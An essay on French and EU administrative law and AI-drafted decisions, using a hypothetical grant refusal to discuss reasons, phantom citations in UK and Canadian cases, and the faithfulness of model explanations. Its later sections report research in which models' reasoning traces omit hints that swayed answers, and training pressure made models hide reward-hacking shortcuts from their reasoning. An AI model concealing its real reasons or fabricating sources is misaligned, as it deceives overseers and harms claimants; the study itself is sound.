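The first premise is arguably too strict. The judges referred to the algorithm's "main characteristics" and "operating principles", which an agency can easily describe. It could write that the model receives the applicant's file and the relevant circulars and assesses whether the applicant was at fault. But an agency could describe almost any algorithm in such general terms, including the self-learning ones that worried the senators. The duty of control also requires a detailed explanation of how the algorithm was applied to Ms B., which this description wouldn't provide.

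A deeper objection is that human discretion has no formula either. An official cannot say exactly how much a change of shifts counts against a resignation. The Conseil d'État study observes that citizens have to accept an incomplete understanding of the human brain, and concludes that perfect explainability should not be a precondition for public AI. French law requires an authority to examine the particular circumstances of each case, but Guglielmi argues that a human need not carry out this examination. A model that processes the employer's letter takes more of Ms B.'s circumstances into account than a calculator would. The agency can also rerun her file with a dismissal in place of the resignation, which it could not do under the same conditions with an official.

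This is a good argument for changing the law, but a weaker one for reading the current law differently, because Parliament required rules from algorithms without requiring a formula from officials. There is also a reason to treat officials and algorithms differently. An official who is hard on people who resign affects the files on that official's desk, and colleagues may disagree, whereas a model with the same tendency affects every file in the agency. The tendency works as a general rule, although nobody adopted or published it. This comes close to the senators' complaint that the administration would leave its rule-making power to algorithms.

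The second premise faces a different difficulty, because most taxpayers could not read a tax calculator's source code either. The Conseil d'État study calls access to source code a guarantee on paper for this reason. Yet a tax calculator can lawfully decide alone, because someone can translate its code into a sentence such as "11 percent of income above 12,000 euros". The same is largely true of CNAF's score, where each coefficient belongs to a named characteristic, whereas a language model has no single weight for a characteristic such as night shifts. Researchers have made progress in understanding neural networks, but in 2022 the study still described formal proof that such a network meets its requirements as very distant. Advances in research could therefore make the second premise false without any change in the law.

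The third premise is the weakest because an agency can write a prompt that leaves the agent very little discretion. The agency could instruct the agent to count a resignation in the past six months as fault unless the employer had changed the applicant's working hours beforehand. A good model would then grant Ms B.'s application almost every time, and the agency could give her that instruction as the rule.

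Even a small error rate affects many people when the agency has many applicants. If tests show that the agent follows the rule in 99.5 percent of files, and the agency decides 20,000 files a year, about 100 people each year will receive a decision that the disclosed rule does not explain. A critic could say that the model's weights, not the prompt, determined those decisions. A court might instead treat them as ordinary errors, like a fault in a tax program. That would be reasonable, since anyone wrongly refused could compare the decision with the rule and show the mistake.

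The argument therefore does not rule out all fully automated decisions by language models. An agent could perhaps lawfully find from a letter that the employer had changed someone's hours and then apply a written rule to that fact, provided that the agency met the other conditions. The argument is much stronger against an agent that is given only the word "fault" to apply. The agency would then be using the model because it had no complete rule to give it.

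Neither conclusion prevents the agency from using the same model under arrangement C, where an official has to decide. The Conseil d'État study calls decision support the blind spot of the French rules because of automation bias. Ms B. could still ask for the four items. If the agency answered "unknown" on the weight given to the night shifts, she could go to the CADA and then to the administrative tribunal. But the tribunal could hardly order the agency to disclose a weighting that the agency does not have.

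## Statements of reasons written by a model

Ms B. can challenge her refusal without knowing how the model weighed the night shifts, as long as the agency has told her why it refused her. The duty to give reasons is older than the rules on algorithms and applies whether a person or a model drafts the letter. A model can write a convincing statement of reasons in seconds, but lawyers disagree about whether such a text fulfils the duty, mainly because they disagree about the purpose of giving reasons.

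### The duty in French and EU law

French authorities had no general duty to give reasons for individual decisions until an Act of 1979, whose rules are now in the Code. Article L. 211-2 requires reasons for refusals of benefits due by right, such as Ms B.'s grant. It also covers, among others, decisions that refuse a permit or attach restrictive conditions to it, reject a claim as out of time, or dismiss an appeal that the person had to make before going to court. It does not cover refusals of discretionary payments, so if the agency were free to choose whom to help, it could turn Ms B. down without explaining why.

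Article L. 211-5 requires the agency to put in writing the considerations of law and fact "qui constituent le fondement de la décision" (that form the basis of the decision). A letter refusing a grant must therefore name the condition the applicant failed and the facts that made her fail it. French courts do not accept stock phrases such as "You do not meet the conditions for the grant", which would fit every refused applicant. It would probably be enough to state that she resigned without a serious reason and that her arrears are therefore her own fault under the grant rules.

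The courts also distinguish whether a decision gives reasons from whether those reasons are sound. If the letter gives a clear but mistaken ground, it satisfies L. 211-5, and Ms B. has to challenge the mistake itself. If it gives no proper reasons, the refusal has a defect of form even if she was never entitled to the grant.

The rule against stock phrases gave judges a rough way to check that someone had looked at the case, since an official who pasted in a standard sentence was easy to catch. The rule works less well against a model, which can mention Ms B.'s name, her dates and her employer's letter in a paragraph that is otherwise the same for everyone who resigns. A judge who sees only her decision letter would think her case had been considered individually.

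In EU law, the duty to give reasons is part of the right to good administration in article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The article binds EU institutions and agencies. National authorities owe reasons under a similar general principle when they apply EU law. According to Pesch, the EU courts require an authority to disclose its reasoning clearly and unequivocally, including the relevant facts, the rules and the decisive legal considerations. They expect less when a decision follows a settled practice. An agency could use this to defend short machine-written letters in routine cases, but could hardly do so in Ms B.'s case if it has never ruled on night shifts.

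### What reasons are for

A statement of reasons can persuade a person that an unfavourable decision was fair. Language models are good at writing persuasive reasons, which may be a problem because a well-written letter can also persuade someone who ought to object.

Reasons also let her challenge the refusal. If the refusal letter mentions her resignation but not the night shifts, she knows to resend her employer's letter and argue that it excuses her. A judge reviewing the refusal will compare the stated ground with the law and the file. For both purposes, a model's paragraph can be as useful as an official's, if the agency is prepared to defend it in court.

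Having to give reasons also disciplines the decision-maker before the letter exists. An official inclined to refuse Ms B. has to explain why a sudden transfer to night work does not excuse her resignation, and may discover that they can't. Nobody can tell from the finished letter whether an official went through this process.

### The case for accepting machine-written reasons

Some European legal scholars argue that administrative law has never required a causal history of a decision. When a caseworker refuses a benefit, the applicant is entitled to a justification that connects a legal rule to the relevant facts, but not to an account of the caseworker's brain activity, upbringing or mood. These scholars consider a model's internal computation equally irrelevant. In their view, a sound justification gives the applicant what the law promises, and a court can annul the decision if the justification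 is unsound.

Officials also rationalise their decisions. A caseworker may dislike an applicant within a minute of opening the file and look for a legal ground afterwards, and the letter will not reveal this. Requiring a true causal account only from machines would hold them to a standard that no official meets. Although Parliament requires disclosure of rules only for algorithms, its requirement for reasons in L. 211-5 does not distinguish between human and machine authors.

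Defenders of this view have proposed testing machine drafts blind. A person and a model each write a draft for the same file, and a senior official picks the better one without knowing who wrote which. The American law professor Eugene Volokh has a similar idea for courts. He would let judges use a program's written opinions once they are indistinguishable from those of expert human judges. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) describe and reject this idea in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*.

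A blind comparison measures how well a draft reads, so it would expose clumsy writing and weak legal argument. It would reveal a citation of a nonexistent document only if the senior official looked for the document.

The law sometimes considers what caused a decision, so the claim that it ignores causes is also too broad. French courts annul a decision if the authority used its power for an improper purpose, even if the stated reasons are respectable, and under discrimination law it matters whether someone's origin affected the outcome. Pesch imagines a model that grants a building permit to an applicant with a German name but refuses it in an otherwise identical case when the name is Arabic. The refusal could still include a plausible planning reason, and somebody would have to change the name and run the model again to discover the real one.

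Critics can also point to the wording of L. 211-5, which refers to the considerations that form the basis of the decision, not just any that could have justified it. Danish law likewise requires the reasons to be truthful. A defender can reply that an authority has no mind of its own, so the basis of its decision is the ground on which it officially relies. This reply is fair where an official has read the draft and agreed with it. It is much weaker under arrangement D, where an agent decides alone, because nobody at the agency relied on any ground before the letter went out.

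### Changing the ground in court

French procedure gives the defenders some support. In *Hallal*, a visa case decided on 6 February 2004, the Conseil d'État allowed an authority to defend its decision in court on a different ground from the one it had originally given. The judge can accept the new ground on these conditions:

- It rests on the situation as it was on the date of the decision.
- The applicant has had an opportunity to respond to it.
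- It is legally sufficient to justify the decision.
- The authority would have made the same decision if it had relied on this ground from the start.
- The change does not deprive the applicant of a procedural guarantee attached to the new ground.

Suppose the judge finds that the night shifts did excuse Ms B.'s resignation. The agency could then argue that the arrears were her fault because, a month before the refusal, she had turned down her landlord's offer to let her pay later. If the judge accepts this, the refusal is upheld on a ground that neither the model nor the official mentioned at the time. A legal system that permits this can hardly require every letter to record how the decision was made.

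But the fourth condition also raises a question about causes, because the judge has to work out what the authority would have done. The judge can infer this from the file and the agency's usual practice if an official studied the case, but an official who signed the draft without reading it had no view to reconstruct. The agency could add the landlord's offer to the prompt, run the model 50 more times, and report that it proposed a refusal in, say, 48 of them. This would show what the model would have drafted, but it would show what the agency would have decided only if the agency adopts whatever the model drafts. Proving that would also prove that the agency's officials don't make the decisions.

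*Hallal* lets an authority replace a bad ground, but does not excuse a letter that contained no proper reasons. It also matters less where the tribunal itself decides what a claimant is entitled to, as in RSA disputes.

### Explanations that follow a score

Pasquale and Malgieri are concerned about a system that decides first and explains later. They discuss disability insurance in the United States, where the Social Security Administration already uses text-matching software to find applicants with certain grave diseases and speed up their claims. They imagine a more ambitious program that scores the words in a claim. In their example, an applicant needs 100 points. She loses 50 points if her medical record shows that she can walk, but only 25 if she needs a walker and can walk just 300 feet. Machine learning might then change the deduction to 20 points in one group of cases and 30 in another,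 and keep adding exceptions until nobody could explain the total.

The agency might then ask a chatbot trained on past opinions to write the missing explanation. The chatbot could cite the applicant's ability to stand for short periods, even though the points that decided her case came from an exception no one has ever read. Pasquale and Malgieri call such explanations "misleading post hoc constructs" and would reject them even if they contained no factual errors, because the applicant would be arguing against reasons that had nothing to do with the result.

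This objection is convincing where one system produces the outcome and another the reasons, as in a version of arrangement A where the software scores applicants by a method nobody can follow. It is weaker under arrangement C, where the outcome and the reasons arrive in one draft and an official can reject both. Pasquale and Malgieri also argue that predicting the next word is not legal reasoning, but how a model produces an analysis doesn't show that the analysis is wrong. Pesch would accept a model that merely simulates legal reasoning if it does so well enough.

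Pasquale and Malgieri would let software approve a small number of urgent and obvious benefit claims without written reasons, but never refuse a claim that has passed a low threshold of plausibility. Of 1,041,383 people who applied for US disability insurance in one year, 36 percent succeeded at first and 59 percent in the end, so roughly 240,000 people had to wait for their benefits, some of them for years. The proposal fits French law quite well, because L. 211-2 requires reasons only for unfavourable decisions. An agency could let a model approve the clear cases, subject to the rules on automated decisions, and leave Ms B.'s case to an official.

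Other critics start from the duty to give reasons. In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck (2022) examine whether EU bodies can still give meaningful reasons when AI systems inform their decisions. They conclude that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the AI Act, then a draft, filled the gaps. According to Pesch, they think an authority must be able to explain how the system weighed the different factors, because otherwise it cannot explain its decision. Ms B.'s agency could not do this, because it does not know how its model weighed the night shifts.

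Pesch disagrees with them about language models because a draft letter from such a model contains a legal argument, which an official can check against the file and the statute without knowing anything about the model's weights. A risk score contains no reasons, so an authority that relies on one has to extract them from the system or do without.

### When an official may adopt the model's reasons

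Pesch starts from the premise that the reasons in a model's text always differ from the reasons the model generated it. For example, a model might write that a building would stand too close to the boundary when the applicant's street had influenced its output, because the authority had refused many people who lived there. "Always" is probably too strong. Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match the factors that produced its answer, and their experiments show how often and when the two differ.

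Pesch concludes from this premise that if a decision goes out without meaningful human involvement, the model's reasons cannot fulfil the duty, however transparent they look. But an official who thoroughly checks the draft adopts its reasons as their own, even without changing a word. In Pesch's view, how the model works then explains only why the authority decided faster, and no longer matters to the applicant or the court.

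Pesch attaches practical conditions to the second conclusion. Officials have to know the limits of language models in general and have experience with the one they use. The authority should design the system to encourage scrutiny, for example by having it insert occasional errors and warning officials that it does so. It should also test the system before deployment with the officials who will use it, on the type of decision they will make. Pesch is less enthusiastic about adding an explanation of how the model reached its result, because this can make a wrong draft look more reliable.

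The reasons given to Ms B. would therefore be valid under arrangement C if the official really reviewed her case, and invalid under arrangement D. French law sets a slightly different limit. It permits fully automated decisions, and nobody objects to the reasons on a tax bill on the ground that no official has read them. But those reasons follow from the same rules that produced the bill. A French court could therefore accept the reasons on a tax bill and still reject an agent's account of why Ms B. was at fault.

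Pesch's claim that a model's output is fully verifiable is a weak point in the argument. If the draft never mentions the night shifts, an official can confirm every sentence in it and still adopt reasons that omit Ms B.'s best argument.

#### Losing the discipline of writing

Pesch concedes that very good models could defeat one purpose of giving reasons, because officials will be tempted to issue a convincing draft without assessing the case. Pasquale and Malgieri describe the same danger for judges. A judge who starts with a snap judgment and a vague idea of the statute may have second thoughts when writing the opinion, but a tool that readily supplies arguments for the judge's first view makes this less likely. A judge in Colombia has already used ChatGPT to write part of a ruling on an autistic child's right to health.

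An official could ask a model to write both a refusal and an approval in Ms B.'s case. The refusal might state that she gave up a secure income without having another job, and that she could have contested the night shifts first. The approval might state that her employer changed an essential condition of her work, and that a reasonable person could refuse to accept it. Either letter would satisfy L. 211-5. A good letter was at least weak evidence that the decision was defensible when officials had to write it themselves, but it is almost no evidence of that when a model can write either letter on request.

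The older practice had flaws too. Officials have long assembled refusals from standard text, and most of the UK asylum caseworkers who answered the 2025 survey felt poorly trained to write them. An official who has to defend a draft to a colleague may think harder than one who pastes in a paragraph. An agency could also ask officials to note their own view of the disputed point before they open the draft. This would use some of the time that agencies adopt drafting models to save, but a few lines on whether the night shifts excuse Ms B. would take much less time than a whole letter.

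### A policy note on Morocco

In July 2026, a judge of the UK's Upper Tribunal examined the Home Office's refusal to grant asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. The woman said she had fled a forced child marriage, rape and years of violence, and that her husband would kill her if she returned. The Home Office had cited a country policy note of July 2021, which supposedly showed that Morocco offered women in her position enough protection.

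The judge could not find the note (CPIN) in public records, and the ministry's own country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, which draws on a report in The Guardian, quotes the judge's conclusion that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), from the Moroccan news site Bladi, also reports that the document had probably never existed.

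The ministry then produced an unpublished internal note that it had not disclosed during the proceedings. The note, which mentioned widespread child marriage and the lack of an explicit offence of marital rape, did not support the claim that women at risk of forced marriage or violence at home would be safe in Morocco. A French authority that tried to defend its decision under *Hallal* with such a note would probably have failed, because the note does not justify the refusal.

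Nobody has proved that the caseworker used AI. The judge found that the references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence" and that, if AI had invented the note, this would be an extremely serious failing. The ministry's spokesperson did not respond to this point. The caseworker could have used the ministry's own policy search tool, a public chatbot or neither. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell claimants when it uses AI, so the woman could not have found out from her letter.

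The judge compared relying on the note to relying on bogus evidence and treated it as a serious procedural irregularity. But the tribunal was still considering the woman's appeal when these reports appeared, and whether it has since ruled is unconfirmed.

### A quotation in *Horvath*

In 2024, the Refugee Protection Division of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board took away the refugee status of a man who had lived in the country since 2016. A Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing a former partner. He said he had known nothing about the charge and that the police force he used to work for had invented it in retaliation.

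Under the Refugee Convention, a person who committed a serious non-political crime before admission to the country of refuge cannot be a refugee. The board therefore had to decide whether harassment was a serious crime. Without naming a judgment, it quoted the Federal Court as stating that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that harassment was. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Federal Court found no such statement in any of its rulings.

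In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, Justice Angus Grant found that the board had relied on what appeared to be a phantom judgment to answer the pivotal question in the case. He distinguished this from forgetting to cite a real judgment, which would have been inconsequential, and from accurately paraphrasing established case law without a reference, which would not have worried him much. He also found several other errors and sent the case back to the board for reconsideration, but did not restore the man's refugee status.

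The evidence of AI use is even weaker than in the UK case. The question never came up in the proceedings, and the judge said it was "completely unclear" where the quotation came from. Peter Ivanyi, the man's lawyer, does not believe AI was involved and suspects that the board carelessly misread some of the large volume of case law the government had submitted. The board's members have instructions not to use AI in their adjudicative work, including writing decisions, which makes AI use less likely but does not rule it out.

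### Who answers for a false citation

Both judges could identify the defect without knowing what had caused it, which supports applying the same standard to human and machine reasons. If claimants had to prove that an authority used AI before they could complain about a nonexistent source, neither claimant in these cases could have done so. But both errors were found only because somebody looked for the source. In a blind comparison of drafts, a confident reference to a policy note or a judgment would probably have counted in the draft's favour.

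Most of the false citations that reach British courts come from the parties. The barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 incidents by late October 2026. In his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64 concern people who represented themselves, 18 concern lawyers or law firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. An entry does not prove that anyone used AI, and the figures do not show which group makes more mistakes.

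Lawyers can be severely sanctioned for such errors. On 25 August 2026, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal removed a foreign lawyer, Kumar, from the professional register. Kumar had submitted non-existent cases generated by AI, and used AI again after the first errors had come to light (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*). Nobody alleged dishonesty. The tribunal was also considering a separate criminal conviction, but it would have imposed the same sanction for the AI use alone. It warned that a lawyer is always responsible for accuracy. In *Horvath*, by contrast, the court's order affected the decision but not the person who wrote it.

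If Ms B.'s letter cited a circular that did not exist, she would have a good argument against that ground. But the agency could ask the court to accept another ground under *Hallal*, so she might expose the false citation and still not get the grant. She would also have to look for the circular to discover the error, and few people doubt an official reference. Software could check whether each cited text exists before the letter goes out. Checking whether a real text supports the sentence that cites it is harder. If Ivanyi is right, the phantom quotation in *Horvath* arose from a misreading of real case law.

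## Faithful explanation and how far language models achieve it

Even if every source cited in Ms B.'s refusal is real, nobody can tell from the letter whether the ground it gives is what led the model to propose a refusal. The draft may cite her resignation when something else in her file was decisive. Lawyers disagree about whether a statement of reasons has to disclose what led the model to its proposal. Other duties clearly depend on that information, such as the French duty to disclose the parameters as applied to her case and the CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

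### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. A developer could train a program on explanations written by people and use it to explain a model's decisions. Its explanations would read well but might not match how the model reached those decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on a wrong account of the prediction, which may be the worst possible case.

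It follows that people can't test faithfulness by reading. If they already understood how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights because they would distrust answers that seemed to be based on punctuation, but the highlighted text would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

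In practice, the two qualities may go together to some extent. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them but urged caution because it covered only a small number of models. Even a strong correlation across models would not show that a particular letter has both qualities.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so a critic can always find some input for which it fails. They would ask how faithful a model's explanations are for a given task and type of input. An agency might then find that its model's explanations are faithful for findings on income but much less so for findings on fault.

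### Three accounts of the same refusal

A model can produce an account of Ms B.'s refusal at three moments. The examples in the table refer to a landlord's letter complaining about noise. Both the examples and the letter are invented.

| Account | When the model writes it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the draft | "The landlord describes a difficult tenant. The resignation offers a ground for refusal." |
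| Reasons in the draft | As part of the letter | "You resigned without a serious reason." |
| Account on request | After the draft, when someone asks | "The resignation was the main factor." |

The model generates the trace first and processes it when writing the draft, so the trace can influence the outcome, but it does not necessarily do so. The reasons in the draft can also come too late to influence the outcome. If the letter opens with "We have decided to refuse your application", the model generates every later sentence after it has stated the outcome.

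An explanation that the model writes on request after the refusal cannot have influenced it. If an official asks for such an explanation the next day in a new conversation and supplies only the file and the letter, the model has no more information about the earlier run than any other reader of those documents.

### Measuring the effect of a fact

The most direct way to test any of these accounts is to change a fact in the file and run the model again. Because the model's output varies, one run of each version isn't enough. The effect of a fact is the share of runs that end in refusal on the file as it stands, minus the share with that fact changed:

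$$\text{effect} = r_{\text{file}} - r_{\text{changed}}$$

Suppose the agency runs its model 100 times on Ms B.'s file, and 82 runs propose a refusal. The refusal letter gave her resignation as the reason, so the agency changes the file to say that her employer made her redundant. Now 80 of 100 runs propose a refusal. The agency then restores the resignation and removes the landlord's letter about noise, which the refusal letter didn't mention, and the number falls to 31.

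| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs | Effect of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 82 | |
| Resignation changed to redundancy | 80 | 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02 |
| Landlord's letter removed | 31 | 0.82 − 0.31 = 0.51 |

With only 100 runs of each version, chance affects these figures. The standard error of the second effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100} + \frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{100}} \approx 0.06$$

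and that of the first is almost the same. The true effect of the resignation therefore probably lies between −0.09 and 0.13, and that of the landlord's letter between 0.39 and 0.63. The refusal names the wrong cause. A careful reader would not have noticed, since Ms B. did resign and a resignation is a respectable ground for refusing the grant.

If the agency had run each version only once, it could easily have missed this. With the landlord's letter removed, there was still a 31 percent chance of a refusal, and a refusal would have suggested that the letter made no difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests of models' accounts of themselves on this point, because both the answers and the explanations can vary from run to run.

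### Comparing effects with explanations

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general score. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, and chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30 times, and its explanations still did not mention gender. If gender had been irrelevant, it would still have chosen the 26-year-old about 74 times.

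For the full score, a second language model lists the facts in a question and writes altered versions in which one of them is different or missing. The researchers measure the effect of each alteration by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities *p′* of the answers after the change with the original probabilities *p*:

$$D = \sum_y p'(y)\,\ln\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}$$

For Ms B., removing the landlord's letter gives

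$$0.31 \ln\frac{0.31}{0.82} + 0.69 \ln\frac{0.69}{0.18} \approx 0.63$$

while changing the resignation gives about 0.001. The researchers also record how often the explanations present each fact as influential. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two sets of numbers. It is 1 if the explanations mention facts in proportion to their effects and negative if they tend to mention the wrong ones. With only two facts, as in Ms B.'s example, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, which is one reason why Matton and colleagues pool information across many questions.

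They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 answers to each version of a question:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The margins of error are wide. For GPT-4o on the medical questions, the plausible range runs from 0.05 to 0.65, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. All three models are also old by now. But the individual cases show how an explanation can mislead. One medical question described a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at a sports practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less effect.

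The score also doesn't measure how serious an omission is. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social bias questions, but its explanations more often left out the influence of bias. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out the influence of a kind of caution. For example, it declined to say which of two men was incompetent, citing the ambiguity of the question, but often picked one when the researchers removed the information that one was rich and the other poor.

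### Interacting facts and unrealistic files

Changing one fact at a time can miss how facts interact. Suppose the agency makes both changes to Ms B.'s file, and only 5 runs out of 100 propose a refusal. Without the landlord's letter, the resignation has an effect of 0.31 − 0.05 = 0.26, compared with 0.02 when the letter is present. So the model treats resignation as a reason to refuse, but in her file the landlord's complaint nearly always leads to a refusal anyway. It would be wrong to tell her that the resignation was irrelevant to the model in general.

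If either of two facts would be enough for a refusal, changing only one has no effect, so by this measure neither appears to matter. An agency could also test pairs, but a file with 30 facts has 435 pairs, which would take 43,500 runs at 100 runs each. The agency can also measure the effect of the landlord's letter only if someone thinks to remove it.

Altering a file may also produce one that no real applicant could have. If the agency changes "resigned" to "made redundant" in the application form but leaves the employer's letter as it was, the model may propose a refusal because the two documents contradict each other. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report that Matton's method produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. They prefer to compare real records that differ in one or two respects. This avoids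 impossible cases but makes it harder to tell which difference changed the model's output. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when facts are correlated, and suggest changing several facts together.

Editing a file can itself affect the model's decision. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found that an irrelevant sentence changed a model's choice more often when it appeared in the profile of an option the model had just criticised than when it appeared in another profile. Ms B.'s agency should therefore also test the effect of removing an irrelevant document of about the same length, such as an electricity bill. If that reduced the refusals to 35, the length of the file would be a better explanation than the landlord's complaint.

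The measure also doesn't show why a fact had its effect. The model might have associated noise with irresponsibility, or the letter's angry tone might have carried over into the draft. Different methods rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

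### Explanations of benefit refusals

The experiment closest to administrative practice concerns arrangement A, where rule-based software decides and the model only writes the explanation. Arunkumar V (*Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, 2026) wrote programs that apply the US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four sets of rules that control access to computer systems. Twenty language models received the rules, a request and the refusal, and wrote 141,750 explanations in total. Because the programs are fully known, Arunkumar V could calculate exactly whether someone who acted on an explanation could succeed with a new application.

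In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit of 100,000 dollars and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone was enough for a refusal. The model Gemma 4 explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the correct regulation. This was true, but it left out the home, so if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would refuse it again.

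A faithful explanation can thus be incomplete in a way that delays the applicant by months. The case also shows the weakness of changing one fact at a time. Changing only the assets or only the home would not change the decision, although each was a sufficient ground for it.

Several independent reasons for refusal often apply at once in benefit cases, because each condition can exclude an applicant on its own. In six of the seven rule systems, citing only one of these reasons almost never gave the applicant a way to succeed. A language model reviewing the explanations approved nearly all of them when asked whether the stated reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, a strong model did identify the bad ones.

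Among the newest models, the five from Anthropic and OpenAI gave a usable explanation in 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several reasons. Four smaller models did so in 40 to 77 percent of these refusals without a reasoning trace, and in 89 to 99 percent when they wrote one first. Most of the models that reasoned first still had difficulty with refusals that had four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve.

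These are good results for arrangement A, but they don't carry over to arrangement C, where the model itself proposes the outcome. In the experiment, the correct reasons were in the rules, and a model could work them out from the same documents as anyone else. When a model decides that Ms B. was at fault, there is no separate program that contains the true reasons.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system closer to arrangement C, in which a model sorts suspected money-laundering cases and cites evidence from the file. The researchers removed an important piece of evidence and measured whether the explanation and citations changed accordingly, as they should in a faithful system. A system that only retrieved documents scored 0.57, and adding automatic checks with altered facts raised the score to 0.76. The share of cases in which the system could identify a change that would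 reverse the outcome also rose, from 0.41 to 0.58. Checking for faithfulness therefore seems to improve it, but even at 0.76, the result may not depend on a good deal of the cited evidence.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace can leave out the real reasons for an answer, although it looks like the best place to find them because the model writes it before the answer and nobody intends it for the applicant. Researchers usually test whether a trace includes what influenced the answer by planting a hint in the question. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

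In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. They used six types of hint. According to Young's summary, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 percent of traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

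Young extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace openly relied on the hint. It did so in 70 percent of these cases on average, and the rates for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent. They also differed by type of hint:

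| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Influenced answers whose trace relied openly on it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 percent |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9 percent |
| Hidden data mark this answer as correct | 69.9 percent |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 percent |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 percent |

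The two hints that appeared least often in the traces are the ones an agency is most likely to give its model by accident. A drafting agent receives something like the first hint if it finds one of its own earlier refusals in the database, and something like the second if an official begins with "I am inclined to refuse". On this evidence, the trace may well omit either influence.

These percentages are uncertain because they depend on the test and the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of what counts as mentioning the hint. A procedure that first searched the traces for keywords found the expert's opinion in 97 percent of the relevant cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 54 percent. Judges can disagree because a trace can mention the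 expert and still present the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rougher keyword count. About 87.5 percent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Someone who receives only the final text can therefore lose most of the evidence. Ms B. is in that position if the agency sends her the letter without the trace. The gap doesn't show that the models were hiding anything, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room to discuss hints.

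#### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can widen the gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, rose by 26 percent, while wording about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

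In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of such wording stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. This was a single small run, but Anthropic's 2025 experiment suggests something similar. When training led models to exploit hints for higher scores, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of their reasoning traces.

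The same thing could happen to an agency with good intentions. Suppose it finds traces in which the model comments on landlords' complaints, and fine-tunes the model with a penalty for such comments. The comments would disappear, and the managers might believe they had solved the problem. Only a test like the one on Ms B.'s file would show whether the complaints still affected the outcome.

#### When the task needs written steps

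Defenders of traces reply that hint experiments are unfair because a hint gives the model the answer, leaving it nothing to reason about. When a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to write down the decisive information, which makes the trace more informative.

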